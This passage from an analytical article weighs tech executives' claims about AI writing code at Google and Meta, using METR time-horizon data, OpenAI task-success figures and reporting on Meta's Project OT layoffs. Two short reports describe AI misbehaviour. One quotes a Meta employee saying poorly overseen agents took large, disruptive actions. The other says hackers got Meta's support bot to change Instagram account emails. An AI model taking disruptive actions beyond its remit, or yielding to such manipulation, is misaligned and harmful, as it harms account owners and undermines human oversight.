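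He also described pressure to inflate estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. This is a serious allegation because claims such as "six times faster" depend on such estimates, as does any figure for the hours AI has freed. 404 Media did not report that anyone had inflated the migration figure or the 10%. Its evidence consists of jokes and accounts from a few anonymous employees, and people who are happy with their tools have less reason to call a reporter.

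Google's own researchers heard the same complaints about checking and review, which makes the complaints easier to believe. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes an analysis of 1,110 written survey responses from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. The engineers reported that AI sped up all ten activities in the analysis, from writing code to learning. They also reported extra checking in all ten, and some said that colleagues were producing code faster than anyone could comfortably review it. Baolin and Harvey tell managers to stop measuring productivity by counts of accepted code.

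Google's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company refines its tools in response to feedback, and that it was "critical that we maintain humans in the loop". After the story appeared, Google asked the site to publish a slightly different statement, which omitted the line about humans, according to an editor's note quoted by Willison (2026). The change may have been a routine press-office edit. But if human review is as slow as the engineers say, Google could work much faster by doing less of it, and would then lose the safeguard that Pichai cited when he first announced the share.

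## Has Meta got its AI mid-level engineer?

Pichai and Nadella were describing code their companies already had, whereas Mark Zuckerberg's best-known statement was a forecast for a date that has now passed.

On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". He expected it to be expensive to run at first and cheaper later. He said AI engineers would eventually write much of the code in Meta's apps.

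Headlines turned this into a forecast that AI would replace Meta's mid-level engineers. The forecast had some basis, since Zuckerberg had said that AI would eventually write code that people were then writing, but he gave no date and no number of jobs. A few days after the episode, Meta announced that it would cut the roughly 5% of its staff it rated as its weakest performers, which made the forecast easy to believe.

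Zuckerberg was more careful on Meta's earnings call of 29 January. He said 2025 would be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an engineering agent with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer". That could be true even if Meta did not yet have such an agent at work. At LlamaCon in April, in the same conversation where Nadella gave his 20–30% figure, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would do maybe half of Meta's development within a year, and more after that.

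These statements and the headlines amount to three claims: AI could do a mid-level engineer's work by the end of 2025, it would do about half of Meta's development by April 2026, and Meta would need fewer engineers as a result.

### Could AI do a mid-level engineer's work?

METR, whose first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, also measures how long a task AI agents can handle. It times people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years.

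In November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long half of the time, the highest figure it had published at that point. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks had to be only 27 minutes long. So an agent could often finish half a day's work, but an employer could rely on it only for much shorter jobs. An engineer who failed at half of her tasks would need too much supervision to count as mid-level.

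The hours are also less impressive than they sound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An engineer who has worked on the project for years might do it in thirty minutes. On the evidence available at its deadline, Zuckerberg's claim was too early if he meant an AI that could do the whole job, but fairly close if he meant one that could do many of the job's coding tasks.

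OpenAI has since published better evidence about real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress for seven months, although some of it may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, which could matter a lot because success varies widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest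 were serving code, the average would be 36%. Changing to an even split would raise it to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

Agents also need human help with some tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an article on earlier OpenAI results, reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Needing help doesn't by itself disqualify an agent as a mid-level engineer, since mid-level engineers ask questions too.

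More seriously, someone had already chosen these tasks, described them and judged them suitable for an agent. A mid-level engineer on the map service might start with a complaint that road-closure reports keep vanishing. She has to find out whether the fault is in her team's code, ask the person who wrote it why it works that way, and decide whether a quick fix is good enough. She also reviews her colleagues' changes and takes her turn answering alerts at night. An agent that finishes every task it gets would still leave much of this to her.

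Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the whole job. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Although the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, such a rapid increase is hard to dismiss.

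OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents very valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". An employer in late 2026 can give agents a good part of a mid-level engineer's coding, but probably can't give them the whole job without checking their work.

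Zuckerberg was right about the expense. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. In June 2026, The Information reported that Meta planned to limit how much AI its employees could use, as its AI costs reached billions of dollars. Weeks earlier, Meta had been urging them to adopt AI tools.

Meta was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI in building the agent. The Information reported that Meta had asked thousands of engineers to use its own agent, MetaCode, as it raced to catch up. Maher Saba, who runs the Meta organisation responsible for this work, asked each engineer for at least one code change a week and to correct the model when it got something wrong. If Meta had to ask for one change a week, MetaCode was probably not yet most engineers' first choice.

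### Did AI do half of Meta's development?

Meta does not seem to have published a company-wide figure for the share of its code written by AI, so most discussion of this forecast relies on its internal targets. In late 2025, some groups aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes. For the first half of 2026, some teams wanted 65% of their engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI. Particle News attributes the 2026 target to leaked documents.

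The 2026 target is close to Zuckerberg's forecast. If everyone on a team wrote the same amount of code, and 65% of the engineers wrote at least 75% of theirs with AI, at least about 49% of the team's code would be written with AI. But "with AI" includes code that an engineer planned and largely wrote herself, whereas Zuckerberg spoke of development done by AI.

A target also shows only what managers wanted. Particle News reports that Meta's guidance tied performance reviews to the impact employees achieved with AI, which gave engineers a reason to use AI even where it didn't help. Some teams may have met their targets partly by sending trivial edits through an agent.

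Meta has published a few results, but they describe single projects. LeadDev describes a study of WhatsCode, an internal assistant that works on WhatsApp's code. It produced more than 3,000 accepted changes in 25 months, about 120 a month, and helped increase the coverage of WhatsApp's internal privacy rules by a factor of 3.5. That work was useful, but it was very little compared with half of a company's development. More recently, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta's engineers adopted a new way of working with AI to build Forum, an app for conversations in Facebook groups. A new app is probably one of the easier places to work this way.

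Zuckerberg has said that AI is speeding up software development at Meta. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* notes that the company has not disclosed how much time it has saved, whether it needs fewer staff, or how it measures code quality.

### Project OT

Headlines presented the forecast as AI replacing engineers, which had not happened by the end of 2025. But Meta's executives then planned something similar. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how Zuckerberg and his senior colleagues met at his Hawaii compound in January 2026 and devised Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. They wanted AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller teams supervising it.

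Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. They planned to lay off staff, close vacancies and remove people Meta considered poor performers, in one wave in May and another in November. One human-resources executive expected the cuts to match or exceed the roughly 25% of staff that Meta had shed three years earlier.

Zuckerberg called off planning for November on the night of 19 May. Meta went ahead with the first layoffs the next day, cutting about 10% of its staff, or some 8,000 jobs. It moved another 7,000 people into AI roles the same week, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

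Meta confirmed that Project OT existed. In a statement quoted in Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, the company said it had asked some teams to conduct "a scenario planning exercise" covering redeployments, closed vacancies and cuts. It said that 60% was the extreme case for certain teams, and that it never intended to cut the whole workforce by that much. Paul's account also applies the figure to teams. In *The Pulse*, Gergely guesses that Meta had planned a company-wide layoff of 30–40%.

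It's not clear that AI replaced the people who left in May. Meta may instead have cut jobs to help pay for AI. It plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, and Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* cites estimates that this will use up its operating cash for the year. Meta described Project OT partly as a way to reduce costs. It also moved many engineers into producing training data, including software puzzles for AI to solve, so it still needed people who could program, though not to work on its products.

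Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, but any of three developments could have been enough. By May, employees were in open revolt and some investors were questioning Meta's spending. Internal data also suggested that agents were not delivering the productivity gains he had hoped for.

### What Meta's internal figures can prove

Reuters obtained four figures that people now often cite as evidence against AI coding. All of them compare 2026 with the year before.

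| What Meta counted | Change from a year earlier | Source inside Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Post by Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer |
| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% | The same post |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Other internal posts |
| Time that staff spent dealing with those incidents | +70% | Other internal posts |

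Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, dates Bosworth's post to early June. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures, as TechSpot also notes.

The 220% rise in the first row covers code for internal platforms and infrastructure, not all of Meta's code. Many retellings shorten it to "code rose 220%", and Cornelißen likewise writes that code production more than tripled. Infrastructure changes, such as one that makes a database faster, are not necessarily meant to become features. The gap between 220% and 36% therefore doesn't measure how many changes failed to reach users, although it fits the pattern at other firms, where agents increased code much more than finished work.

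A 36% increase in features from roughly the same staff is also substantial. It looks disappointing at Meta because executives had considered running teams with 60% fewer people. A team at 40% of its old size would have to produce two and a half times as much per person to maintain its output.

The 220% increase in code changes is some indirect evidence on Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would do half of development. For every 100 changes engineers used to make, Meta now had 320. If people still made 100 of those and AI made the other 220, AI's share was 69%. The true share would be lower if people were also making more changes, perhaps by splitting their work into smaller pieces. So AI may well have been making half of the code changes in this part of Meta by the forecast's deadline. It is much more doubtful that AI was doing half of the development, because finishing tasks is only part of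 an engineer's job.

The incident figures don't show that AI-written code is unusually dangerous, though they are worrying. Incidents rose 40% while infrastructure changes rose 220%, so the number of incidents per change fell by more than half. Incidents rose about as fast as features. Each incident took about 21% more staff time than before, which could equally be because engineers were repairing code they hadn't written or because they had lost the colleagues who knew the system.

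Gergely reports that Meta's infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work at around the time of the layoffs, including people with critical knowledge of their systems. He argues that a team needs at least six engineers to share night-time alerts properly, while the new "pods" at Meta had three to five people. According to TechSpot, some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May.

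A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, because Meta changed its tools, team structure and engineers' incentives within a few months. There is also no otherwise identical company that adopted agents and changed nothing else to compare it with. Even the 36% rise in features might have happened without AI if managers had asked for more small releases.

The timing of the warnings is better evidence against the agents, because layoffs in May can't have caused problems reported in March and April. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" from the surge in AI-generated code. In April, an employee wrote in an internal post that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

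The best-known failure, by contrast, is weak evidence about AI-written code. In June, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account, by getting Meta's AI customer-support bot to change the email addresses on them. This was a serious flaw in an AI product, but it could have occurred even if people had written all of the bot's code.

In July, Zuckerberg told employees that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. He still expected benefits within three to six months, which puts his new deadline between October 2026 and January 2027. After the May layoffs, he had told staff that he did not expect further company-wide cuts in 2026. The Next Web points out that this does not rule out cuts to individual teams, or further cuts in 2027.
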